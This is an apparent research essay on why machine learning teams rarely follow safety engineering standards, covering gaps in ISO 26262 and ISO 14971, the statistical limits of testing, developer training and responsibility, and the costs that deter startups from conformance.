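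Five of the ten interviewees said that the standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance on developing machine learning models. One pointed out that ISO 26262 sets failure rates for hardware but none for software. Another wanted the standard to cover whether training data are representative. The engineers also struggled to turn requirements into data, because a requirement to collect images in varying weather, for example, does not specify how many should show rain, snow or darkness.

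Because the standards fit the models poorly, companies often base their safety argument on a monitor that uses no machine learning. One developer objected that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor" when it should come from both. The monitor needs computing power that a car may not have available, and it can reject correct detections. The team must also show that the ungraded network can't interfere with the safety-graded monitor running beside it.

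Some of the problems had little to do with the technology. Four interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they could not work out how it might fail. One of them blamed a supplier that would not share the details. A carmaker could partly fix that in its next contract. Four interviewees also reported a lack of guidelines for choosing training data, which Heyn and colleagues link to undocumented habits. A company could change those habits without waiting for a new standard.

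In ten interviews at five companies and in academia, people who take the standards seriously also found real gaps in them, so complaints about the standards are not just excuses from people who haven't read them. Ten interviews can't show how common these views are.

### What has changed since

The car industry's standards now cover machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles. According to ISO's summary, it concentrates on machine learning and describes properties that a team can use to argue that the risk is reasonable, but it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. By February 2026, ISO had listed it for revision. For industry in general, a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes the problems of using AI for functional safety,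 and a joint working group is drafting a specification with actual requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

The technology has made slower progress toward closing the gap. The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they give too little weight to rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. Mathematical proof has been little help so far. The committee reported that the leading tools for proving properties of neural networks work on small image collections and are orders of magnitude short of handling the networks used for vision in cars. For general-purpose models, the committee considers it infeasible to scale these methods enough to give meaningful guarantees. In March 2026, the New Lines Institute, a think tank, argued that models' benchmark scores were still rising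 without matching gains in real-world reliability.

These criticisms apply to the components and don't make the standards irrelevant. If a network can't reach the required level of safety, the team has learned not to rely on it alone. The committee wants to keep the V-model but change it. Its preferred approach starts with a catalogue of driving situations, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. The team sets data requirements for each situation and allows fewer errors where the harm would be worse. A separate team collects its own data for the final checks. This still leaves a gap. The car must also detect when it meets something new, and nobody can check before release that the "new" objects in the tests resemble the ones it will meet on the road.

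### Why testing alone is not enough

If a team can't inspect a model, it might hope to prove the model safe by running it for long enough, but the time required is discouragingly long. If a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−pt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the team needs a run so long that a system failing at rate p would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. Setting e^(−pt) equal to 0.05 gives pt = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the team needs about 3/p hours without a failure. The same shortcut works for separate trials. *Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) explains that after 30 passes and no failures, the failure rate is at most 3/30, or 10%, at 95% confidence.

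| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one device running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours (the ASIL C hardware target) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours (the ASIL D hardware target) | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Testing with a fleet takes less time. To drive the 30 million hours in the second row, 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would need about eight years, and a million cars would need a month. But a carmaker can't put a million cars on the road to find out whether they are safe enough to sell. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. If the team retrains the network halfway through, the hours already driven are evidence about a different component.

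None of this is unique to machine learning. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about conventional programs in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they began working on the problem because some safety-critical systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, the parent of ISO 26262, acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate through statistical testing.

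Software standards require specifications, reviews and analysis to make up for the limits of testing. Most of those checks cannot be applied to a learned component, so its assurance depends more on testing, which was never sufficient on its own. This is the most serious technical problem with applying the standards to machine learning, and rewording the coding rules would not solve it.

### Making the system safe around the model

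The usual reply is that safety is a property of the whole system, so a team can make the system safe even if it can't fully check one part. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from system safety, a field that has dealt with software-based automation for decades. Even a team that can't interpret a network's weights can ask who could get hurt, limit what the network controls, retest after each change and collect reports of near misses.

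Safeguards also reduce the amount of testing needed. The relevant rate is how often the car does something dangerous, which is much lower than the network's error rate. A network that gets one image in a thousand wrong and processes ten images a second makes 36 mistakes an hour, but most of them may do no harm if the next image corrects them. Suppose the network creates a dangerous situation less than once in 1,000 hours, and a separate radar-based brake misses fewer than one in 10,000 of these. If the two fail independently, the car has a dangerous failure less than once in 10 million hours. The team can support the first figure with 3,000 failure-free hours and the second with 30,000 successful catches, perhaps on a test track. This is a lot of work, but far less than the 3,400 years of driving needed to test the combined rate directly.

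The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. The camera and the radar may both miss a child who runs out from behind a van. Butler and Finelli were also pessimistic about systems with backup software, for much the same reason: the case for backups assumes that separately written programs fail independently. The team therefore has to argue for independence on engineering grounds, for instance by showing that the system uses different sensors and different methods.

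A simple safeguard also has to be good enough for the job. Salay and Czarnecki describe a "safety envelope", in which ordinary code keeps the car away from every obstacle and the network only improves the driving within that limit. This works if treating all obstacles alike is acceptable, but not if the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is a person.

### A trial on image generators

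Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tested part of this reply on text-to-image models. These models are a good test because they are opaque and have many uses, and practitioners interviewed in 2022 had doubted that FMEA or STPA would suit them. The researchers drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such systems, then applied both methods, unaltered, to three stages of a product's life. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

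| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker working for a client | 11 | 9 |

The two lists overlap, so the totals overstate the number of separate problems. Some entries were already well known, such as filters that let sexual images through. Others were new as far as the researchers knew. One FMEA entry was that a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that particular social groups use, so artists from those groups might find the model did not understand them. STPA also found problems between people. For example, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might specify the filters too late for the product team to build them.

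The researchers found all of this without knowing any details of the model, which supports the claim that hazard analysis doesn't require a readable component. They handled the problem of intended use by analysing a single use, a film-maker's storyboard. At their pace, analysing a hundred uses with one method would take 1,000 to 1,200 hours, which a large company could manage, but the analysis would still miss any use that nobody had thought of.

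The trial doesn't show that the analyses were complete or that they would have made a product safer. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. They compared their findings with published research, but not with what they might have found in ten hours of ordinary brainstorming. The harms were mostly social, such as stereotyped or degrading images, so the result may not fully apply to injuries. The researchers did not analyse the model's architecture, which they found hard to divide into components or to draw as a control structure.

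FMEA's score for the likelihood of a failure may also be little better than a guess when the model is opaque. This is a bigger problem for claiming that a risk is acceptably low than for deciding what to fix first. *The Safety of Autonomy* mentions other work that extends FMEA to machine learning and applies hazard analysis to training data, but it still finds a gap between safety specialists and ordinary machine learning practice.

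### Which complaints hold for which parts

The complaints about specifications, traceability and code coverage hold for much of ISO 26262 Part 6, and most fully for its coding rules. Similar complaints probably hold for IEC 62304, which also requires detailed design and verification of individual units, but neither assessment by the Waterloo researchers covered it. The complaint about retraining doesn't excuse a team from change control, although retraining does make it more expensive.

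ISO 14971 suits machine learning better, because most of its steps concern the device and the patient rather than the code. A manufacturer can identify hazards, add controls and follow up incidents whether a programmer wrote the software or a training run produced it. Estimating probabilities is difficult, as it already was for ordinary software. The standard fits badly only when there is no stated use to start from, which is a much bigger problem for the developer of a general-purpose model than for the company that turns the model into a product.

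A technical mismatch can therefore explain why a machine learning team does not claim conformance to ISO 26262 Part 6, but not why a team with a finished product and a known group of users has never written down how the product could hurt them.

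## What are machine learning developers taught, and what do they count as their job?

A team that has the chance to analyse its product's hazards may not do so because its members never learned how, or because they know the product could hurt people but think somebody else should deal with it. There is some evidence for both explanations, but more for the second.

### Degrees and licences

People come to machine learning mainly from computer science and statistics, often through a research degree. *More Engineering, No Silos* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier research on how data science and software engineering courses differ. Data science courses concentrate on statistics, algorithms and training models, typically with a fixed dataset, and students don't usually put the model into use or build a system around it. Software engineering courses deal more with whole systems,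 and with trade-offs when time, money and information are short. Hazard analysis starts from a system and the people around it, so a student who has only handed in a model and its accuracy score has had little reason to learn it.

Accreditation rules in the United States differ in a similar way. ABET, which accredits engineering and computing degrees, expects engineering graduates to be able to design for public health, safety and welfare. Its general criteria for computing degrees cover secure computing and the effects of computing on society, but not system safety. The engineering criteria don't require any particular method, though, so students in either field can graduate without hearing of FMEA. Accreditation is also voluntary, and departments can teach more than the criteria require. Nobody seems to have counted how many machine learning degrees include hazard analysis.

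Licensing also matters little in practice for American software engineers. Texas began to license them in 1998, but a year later the ACM, the largest society for computing professionals, opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The national council that writes engineering licence exams introduced one for software in 2013 and last held it in 2019. Only 81 people had taken the exam when the council announced it would end.

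The lack of a licence only partly explains why machine learning teams rarely adopt safety standards. A licence gives an engineer a personal duty to the public and something to lose by approving dangerous work. But many of the mechanical and electrical engineers who design cars and medical devices have no licence either, because most states exempt engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products. Their employers still use ISO 26262 and ISO 14971 because of pressure from regulators or customers, or the risk of lawsuits.

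### What earns a researcher credit

Machine learning researchers build their reputations largely by publishing at a few conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML. The usual way to get a paper accepted is to show that a new method beats older ones on a benchmark, a shared dataset with a score. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that researchers rely too heavily on predictive performance to judge a method's worth. But the system has worked extremely well for improving performance. The National Academies committee credits ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with spurring researchers to develop the deep learning methods that transformed computer vision.

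The trouble is that an average score treats all mistakes alike. Suppose two networks label 10,000 photographs of things on the road, and 100 of the photographs show a person:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in total | 300 | 350 |
| People missed | 40 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 96.5% |

Network A scores higher on the benchmark, but a safety engineer would much prefer B. The engineer would still refuse to let B control the brakes alone, because it misses one person in 50.

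The committee makes the same contrast with real figures, giving 97.0% as the best accuracy on ImageNet and an error rate of one in a billion as a common baseline for a safety-critical system that includes an algorithm. The comparison is a bit loose, because the first figure is per image and engineers usually state the second per hour of operation. The 97.0% also comes from a 2019 paper and appears to count an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Still, researchers who compete over 97% are clearly working towards a different goal from engineers who need 99.9999999%.

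In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the values that researchers express in the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions. Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need in society that the work might serve. Only two mentioned that the work could have a bad effect, and one of those did not discuss the possibility.

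These numbers describe famous research papers, not product teams, and some of the papers may concern mathematics with no obvious potential for harm. But company researchers co-wrote 55% of the 2018 and 2019 papers, up from 24% a decade earlier, so this research culture extends beyond universities.

The figure of 98% is also out of date. NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement on broader impacts in 2020 but soon replaced it with a checklist, as Ashurst, Hine and Sedille (2022) describe in *AI Ethics Statements*. One question on the checklist is whether the authors discussed possible negative effects on society. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces a recent version, in which the conference tells authors that it expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application. That is reasonable guidance for mathematicians, but it means that a student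 can publish several good papers without ever having to work out who could get hurt.

Developers respond to recognition as well as rules. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. One, a university researcher, said that conference audiences don't ask what ethical steps he took: "they just want to see your result." In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) compare deep learning research to the Wild West and remark that impressive applications bring more fame than better engineering practices. They write that safety engineering is full of conservatism. Committees write standards by collecting the best practices already available, so standards inevitably lag behind research.

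The National Academies committee concludes that the two communities need a new engineering discipline between them, in which machine learning researchers think about whole systems and safety engineers accept the peculiarities of learned components. That is rather vague, but the committee also makes a more practical suggestion, which is to publish benchmark datasets for safety-critical uses. Each dataset would divide a task into scenarios and assign a number to the severity of the possible harm in each. Researchers would compete to get the risk below a set limit, even if the dangerous scenarios turned out to be more common than expected. Network B would beat network A on such a benchmark. The suggestion seems promising because researchers already like competing on benchmarks, though these would only measure the harms that the dataset's creators had thought of.

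### Safety engineers who don't know machine learning

People who work on safety-critical systems may also know little about machine learning. In July and August 2017, Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 of them, 20 in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. None called themselves an expert in machine learning. Sixteen could build a machine learning solution, alone or with guidance, 25 had a basic awareness of the subject, and eight knew nothing about it. Twenty-nine agreed that using machine learning in safety-critical products would matter to their organisation, but only ten thought their organisation was well prepared to check such products.

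The researchers recruited through their own project's network and LinkedIn groups on safety-critical development, so they were likely to find more safety specialists than machine learning specialists. Most respondents worked in Europe. The answers are nine years old, and a survey now would probably find more machine learning knowledge. The result isn't a reliable percentage for the profession, but it does show that machine learning developers aren't the only ones who lack training in the other field.

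Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate two problems as more important: that people can't see how a network reaches its answers (a correlation of 0.61), and that it can receive far more different inputs than anyone could test (0.54). Borg and colleagues suspect that non-experts find these problems hard to grasp. If so, a safety assessor who knows little about machine learning could accept weak evidence without realising it.

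But aerospace engineers had combined machine learning with safety engineering about a decade before carmakers needed to. Borg and colleagues found 64 papers on checking safety-related systems that use machine learning, with a first peak between 2002 and 2007 that was mostly about neural networks that adjust an aircraft's flight controls. NASA sponsored two books on the subject. Borg and colleagues recommend that carmakers learn from the aerospace engineers.

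Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, tried to measure the gap in research. They suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems much faster than they were studying whether the results were safe. They searched selected conferences and journals from 2015 to 2020 for papers with a safety-related word and a machine learning term, and found 140:

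| Where the papers appeared | Using machine learning in safety-critical systems | Safety of systems that contain machine learning | Machine learning as a tool for analysing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning | 23 | 19 | 11 |
| Total reported | 38 | 36 | 74 |

Some papers fall under two topics. (The rows also add up to slightly more than the totals, and the survey doesn't explain why.)

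The first two totals are nearly equal, which surprised the researchers. They wondered whether they had missed papers about driving that left out the word "safety" because it seemed too obvious to mention. So they added two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport, and searched those for machine learning terms alone. This time the gap was large. They found no papers on the safety of the learned components in six years of one conference, and only a couple in the other.

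The near-tie in the table is therefore weak evidence of balance, because the search required a safety-related word, which favours authors who already care about safety. The driving result fits the original suspicion better, though it covers only two conferences and comes from a different search. The table also shows that safety researchers published more than three times as many papers on machine learning as a tool for their own work as on the dangers of systems that contain it. The machine learning conferences had more papers on those dangers than the safety journals and conferences did, but they published thousands of papers in total. Research on the dangers rose in 2020, the last year covered.

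### Somebody else's job

Many developers know their work could cause harm, so their education can't fully explain why they don't act to prevent it. Often they think prevention is someone else's job.

Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations, mostly outside the largest technology companies. Fourteen of the organisations built the model first and worked out the product later, so the model's capabilities shaped the product's purpose. Under ISO 14971, a team defines the intended use at the start. A team that builds the model first has made many of its technical choices before anyone can say who will use the product and where.

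The teams also split the work in ways that leave gaps. One team of eight, building a health product for a government client, had a single data scientist, who felt somewhat isolated. The team heard from the client only when something went wrong. At another organisation, a small team made a tool for quality control in production but left the model to four data scientists at a different company, two of whom had some software engineering background. Nahar and colleagues interviewed few managers and no clients, so their account comes mostly from people doing the technical work.

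A company's own description of how it brings a machine learning model into use can leave out the people affected. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, asked staff at financial companies and at the firm that supplied their machine learning software to draw the main steps. The combined map runs from experiments to deployment to monitoring, but it concentrates on the model and its technical measurements and omits much of the setting, including the people and institutions that use the model's output. All the companies used the same supplier, so other industries may do better.

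Widder and Nafus found the clearest cases of developers assigning responsibility to others. Their interviewees worked at eight companies, at three universities and on six open-source projects. They consistently recognised that AI could cause harm, but nearly always thought someone else should address it, usually someone outside their immediate team. Developers of general tools said they couldn't know what people would do with them. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. An engineer who built machine translation demonstrations expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. A technical lead who made virtual reality software for defence clients was closer to the users, but was glad to have programme managers as a "buffer" between them and him.

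Each of these positions makes some sense, because the toolmaker doesn't know the final use and the client can't see how the tool works. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks only arise when several suppliers' components interact. Nobody will find those risks if everyone checks only their own part. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, also point out that AI supply chains lack the modularity of conventional ones. A developer may therefore be wrong to treat a bought-in model as a self-contained part.

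Dividing the work doesn't always have this effect. Carmakers also buy parts from long chains of suppliers, but ISO 26262 requires a carmaker and its supplier to agree in writing on who will do each safety activity. The AI engineers in these interviews had divided the technical work without a similar agreement about the safety work.

Responsibility can also be lost within a single company. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees said of responsible AI, "I don't have time allocated during my normal week," and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Another, who studied how people used his company's product, thought he might answer an ethics assessment better than the software engineers who usually filled it in, but it wasn't his role. Teams often passed this work to contractors or lower-status staff. This arrangement works poorly for hazard analysis, which depends on people who understand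 the design and can change it.

Some developers in health care have the stronger sense of duty one might expect in that field. *Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 40 of the 76 developers of predictive tools for American health care whom researchers contacted. The interviews took place between July 2019 and July 2020 and covered benefits, harms and regulation. They did not ask directly about responsibility, so any comments on it were unprompted. Some developers played down the risk or their part in it, using eight kinds of argument, including that current care is worse, that the clinician makes the decision, that regulation prevents harm, and that the problem affects other people's AI but not theirs.

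Some of these arguments may be right. A clinician often does make the final decision, and a flawed tool can still be better than current practice. But ISO 14971 would require the team to examine such claims. For example, a team that relies on doctors to catch the tool's mistakes should check that doctors do catch them.

A largely separate group of interviewees accepted that their decisions could hurt patients. One described an algorithm for judging insurance claims, where a wrong refusal could leave someone without treatment. The developer had to choose whether the algorithm would err towards paying or refusing, and other people at the company didn't understand the measures well enough to help. The developer preferred to pay, which was humane, but a colleague could have chosen differently. A company that followed ISO 14971 would have set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance.

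Nichol and colleagues don't say how large either group was. They report that few of the developers who recognised the moral side of their work described doing anything to prevent harm, possibly because they didn't know how or felt they had no power to.

Developers who build on ready-made models seem to be in much the same position. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, combines 18 interviews, a survey of 86 people and 874 reported incidents. Developers' practices fell short of their awareness of safety, especially when they were preparing a project and choosing a model. These stages matter because switching to a safer model is easiest before anyone has built a product around the first one. The developers' main difficulty was a lack of concrete policy and guidance.

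Ten of the 18 interviewees had doctorates. They may have been unusually interested in the subject, since the researchers approached 667 people to recruit 13 of them and found the other five through their own contacts. The study's definition of "safety" includes leaked data and biased output as well as physical danger, so it covers a broader range of work than ISO 14971 requires.

### Would better training be enough?

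If every machine learning degree included a compulsory course in hazard analysis but employers changed nothing, graduates would know how to carry out an STPA. Many would still join teams that had no time set aside for one, didn't know the final use of the component they worked on, and had no authority to delay a release.

The most direct evidence on whether developers would use safety engineering methods after being taught them is limited but discouraging. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed a university teacher who had taught students fault tree analysis and saw no sign that they used it later. This is one person's impression, and teachers don't see most of what their former students do.

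The methods also don't seem hard enough for lack of skill to be the main obstacle. Agent developers at IBM managed a bow-tie analysis during an interview, and each of Rismani and colleagues' analyses of image generators took only 10 to 12 hours. A good analysis takes more than that, but a company could teach people to do a first one fairly cheaply. Most companies don't, which suggests they see little reason to. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's review of the research, lists four common barriers to such practices as the belief that technology is neutral, lack of power to act, the division of work into modules, and organisational culture. A course might change the first, but would do much less about the other three.

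When incentives change, developers can take on new concerns without needing a different degree, as happened with privacy. Nearly half of Widder and Nafus's interviewees brought up privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company. The rules had given them a vocabulary and a procedure, and had made companies answerable to outsiders. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) likewise found that regulation forced developers to consider ethical issues and made them more aware of those issues.

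Incentives are not enough, though, if people lack the knowledge to act on them. One engineer struggled to complete a privacy questionnaire because it asked how the data storage was secured, which his team didn't know. People in that position can easily end up complying only on paper. The safety practitioners in Borg and colleagues' survey also worked in industries with strong reasons to care about safety, yet only about a fifth thought their organisations were ready to check machine learning.

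Trained people can also make some difference without any change in incentives. One engineer in Widder and Nafus's study watched a client's videos of garment workers and realised that the system her team was supposed to build would monitor people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She and her colleagues kept the project at low priority until the client went away. Someone trained in hazard analysis might notice such problems earlier and more often. But her team had to stop the project by stalling, which works only if managers don't insist that the work be done.

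Training would therefore probably help most at companies that already have to do safety work but do it badly, and least at companies where nobody is assigned to it. No study has tested this by comparing trained and untrained teams under the same employer. Nichol and colleagues had some chance to examine this, since 35% of their interviewees held advanced health-related degrees, but they couldn't say whether developers who accepted responsibility differed in education from those who didn't.

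The National Academies committee wants to change both what developers are taught and what they count as their job. It proposes that groups deploying machine learning in safety-critical systems face something like the review boards that oversee research on human subjects. Those boards examine a plan before the experiment begins, and researchers can't start until they show that they have completed a course on protecting the people involved.

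## How do startup incentives work against the standards?

Small software firms were turning down process standards long before machine learning became a business. The best-documented case is Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), a scheme in which appraisers grade how well an organisation manages its software development. *The Evolution of the ISO/IEC 29110 Set of Standards and Guides* (O'Connor and Laporte, 2017) reports fewer than 3,500 appraisals worldwide in 2014 and 2015 combined, and many of those were for divisions of the same companies. Ireland had more than 900 software companies but fewer than ten appraisals between 2001 and 2011. *Ignoring "Best Practice"* (O'Connor and Coleman, 2009) gives the same count for 2002 to 2006, so the exact period is uncertain, but in either case at most about 1% of the companies were appraised.

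CMMI covers orderly work in general, so this is indirect evidence about safety standards such as ISO 14971 or ISO 26262. A company can also follow CMMI without paying for an appraisal. But CMMI and the safety standards both require written plans, reviews and records, and a firm that finds these too much work under CMMI will probably object to them in the safety standards too.

### The reasons small firms give

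Laporte, Alexandre and O'Connor (2008), in *A Software Engineering Lifecycle Standard for Very Small Enterprises*, describe a survey by an international working group that wanted to know why such firms avoid software engineering standards. It drew 392 replies from 29 countries, 228 of them from enterprises with up to 25 employees. These small enterprises gave the following reasons:

| Reason for not using standards | Share |
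|---|---|
| Lack of resources | 28% |
| Nobody requires them | 24% |
| The standards themselves (difficult, bureaucratic, little guidance for small firms) | 15% |
| Too time-consuming | 14% |
| Lack of support | 9% |
| Other | 10% |

Money and time together make up 42% of the answers. The 24% who said that nobody required the standards had a problem that a cheaper standard would not solve.

Of these firms, 74% called it very important to be evaluated or certified against a standard, but fewer than 18% held a certificate, compared with 53% of the larger companies in the survey. More than 62% wanted guidance with examples, and 55% wanted light standards with templates. However, the working group recruited respondents through its own contacts, and 156 of the 392 replies came from Colombia and Brazil and only three from the United States. Firms that answer a questionnaire about standards may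 also care more about them than most firms do.

*An exploratory study of why organizations do not adopt CMMI*, by Staples, Niazi and colleagues, used two months of sales records from an Australian company that sold CMMI services. The most common reasons organisations gave for declining were that they were small, the services cost too much, they had no time, and they already used another approach. People don't always tell a salesperson the real reason, but these answers agree well with the survey.

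O'Connor and Coleman carried out 25 interviews at 21 Irish software companies. The main obstacle was what they call the "cost of process". Managers considered documentation the largest part of it, and writing documents takes developers' time away from writing code. The managers treated requirements, design and testing as essential because these were closest to the product, but they often thought they could skip quality plans, measurements and even some project planning. Three of them independently described process activities as a "luxury". Managers like these might well have considered hazard analysis a luxury too, since it adds no feature that a customer can see.

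Many of the managers had used ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards, in earlier jobs and still criticised it. Those who knew CMMI opposed bringing it into their new companies, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. They preferred to seat developers together and let them talk. One manager, whose competitors were all several times larger, said the company's only way to compete was to "make them look old and fat".

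Three of the 21 companies did have ISO 9000 certificates, but all three had sought them for business reasons rather than to improve their software. Another interviewee described people filling in time sheets weeks after a project had finished so that the quality process would pass its audit. This suggests that a certificate can bring in customers without much effect on the work.

### A lighter standard, but not for dangerous software

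The working group behind the survey then wrote ISO/IEC 29110, a standard for organisations, departments and projects of up to 25 people. The group used a subset of ISO/IEC 12207, the general standard for software life cycles, and took a Mexican standard for small and medium-sized firms as a model. ISO/IEC 29110 has four levels, which a firm can move up as it grows. The lowest is for startups and for projects that take at most six person-months. O'Connor and Laporte helped write the standard, so they are not neutral about its merits, but it directly addresses what small firms said they wanted.

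ISO/IEC 29110, the software engineering standard for very small organizations, does little for safety because its general profiles are meant for firms that do not develop critical software. A five-person startup whose program calculates drug doses would need IEC 62304 instead, whose safety classes depend on the possible injury, not on the size of the company. This makes sense because a wrong dose is just as dangerous to the patient when the manufacturer is small. But the startup has to spread a similar set of tasks over far fewer people and far less revenue than a large manufacturer does.

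### Money, time and the first release

Recent estimates of the cost come from Europe, where the EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the detail to standards. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations with between five and about 4,000 employees. Those with experience of similar digital rules said that implementing them often took more than 12 months. Smaller companies tended to postpone compliance because they had more urgent uses for their money and staff. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's website, estimates that compliance costs small and medium-sized firms about €200,000 or more a year and that a single standard takes six to 12 months.

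These figures should be treated as rough. Kilian runs a company that tests AI and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and Jäck works for an institute attached to a venture capital firm. The AI industry has an interest in high estimates when it asks for fewer standards and later deadlines. The figures also concern the AI Act's standards, most of which were unfinished at the time, rather than ISO 14971 or ISO 26262.

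A year is a long time for a startup. Suppose a startup has $3 million and spends $200,000 a month, so it must raise more within 15 months. If it releases a rough version after four months, it can show investors 11 months of sales. If it has to finish a year of conformance work before selling anything, it can show them only three. Founders who care about safety may still choose the first plan, because under the second the company may not survive long enough to sell a safe product.

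There is little evidence that funding rounds have this effect. BSI lists fitting submission timelines to "investors' return expectations" among the challenges for new device makers, and advises them to draw up the regulatory timetable with their investors. O'Connor and Laporte say small firms focus on what will keep them in business for the next six months or so. Neither source measures how often a funding deadline made a company drop safety work.

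Work on early documents can also be wasted because startups change their products so often. Nahar and colleagues found that many organisations build the model before they have settled on a product. Such a team could write a careful hazard analysis for a hospital tool, then find that only insurers are interested and have to redo much of the analysis.

Startups can also benefit from waiting because regulators may postpone deadlines. When Kilian and colleagues did their interviews, the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Some startups had begun to prepare in mid-2023. Those that put the work off have so far lost little, and may have learned to wait next time too.

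### Standards behind a paywall

Manuals for programming tools are usually free to read, but a safety standard typically costs €100 to €300, according to an estimate by Kilian and colleagues. The European committees were planning about 35 standards for the AI Act, so a full set would cost between €3,500 and €10,500. That is a nuisance for a startup, but complying with the standards costs far more, at €200,000 a year.

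The larger effect of charging for standards may be to limit who reads them. A developer can't easily look through a paywalled standard out of curiosity, or check whether it applies before asking a manager to buy it. A 1997 survey covered people who used software engineering standards, mostly at large American companies. Of those who explained why their organisation did not use the standards, 37% said the standards were not available there. Laporte and colleagues cite this result but don't say whether price was the reason.

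In March 2024, the European Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards, which give a product a presumption of conformity with EU law, are part of that law and must be free to read. ISO and the IEC sued the European Commission that December to protect their copyright. They fund part of their work by selling standards, so they would need other funding if access were free.

### A startup certifies its software

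*Certifying a Medical Device as a Startup, Part 1* (2019), published by the AI company Merantix, describes how the company's own developers tried in 2017 to find out online how to certify medical software, and failed. They concluded that companies that succeed at certification hide their knowledge from competitors, and that consultants sell theirs. They had to deal with four standards at once, covering quality management, software, risk management and usability.

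Startups that bought the standards still had to work out how to comply, because the wording left so much open. IEC 62304 requires a manufacturer to verify each software unit and document the results, but a developer has to decide what kind of tests to write, how much of the code they should cover and whether tests of the combined parts also count. An experienced team can use this freedom to choose a method that suits it, but a new team can't tell whether its choice will satisfy an assessor, so it hires a consultant.

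Merantix found that consultants varied widely in quality. Some knew little about software, and some introduced procedures that were outdated or needlessly complicated. A developer at another, much larger healthcare company told Merantix that for every code change, staff had to print a form, sign it and put it in a folder, although the sentence about verifying units doesn't require paper. Merantix blamed most such burdens on bad advice and misread standards, and found the authorities pragmatic. But a German official said good consultants might help a company get certified in six months instead of two years.

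This account is also relevant to the common complaint that safety standards do not suit iterative work. Extreme Programming, a method that uses short work cycles and little documentation, was by far the most popular approach among the companies O'Connor and Coleman studied. IEC 62304 permits short iterations, but approval can still be sequential. A team that releases every week must work out which changes need new tests, new records or a new submission, and a nervous manager or consultant may decide that every change does.

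Merantix is one company, and it does not give the total cost. It also wrote the article to encourage other startups, so it had some reason to present the obstacles as surmountable. But it did get its software certified, so a startup can do the work when it has no other way into the market.

### Who pays for the accident

A startup might sensibly decline to follow a safety standard even when the total benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose its product could cause an accident with total losses of $200 million, and conforming to the standard would cost $1 million and lower the chance of the accident by one percentage point. Conforming would reduce expected losses by $2 million. But the startup would go bankrupt after paying $20 million, and the victims, their insurers and the public would bear the rest. Its own expected losses would therefore fall by only $200,000, which is less than the cost of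 conforming.

| | For the firm | For society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $20 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss avoided (1% of the line above) | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| Cost of conformance | $1 million | $1 million |
| Result | $0.8 million worse off | $1 million better off |

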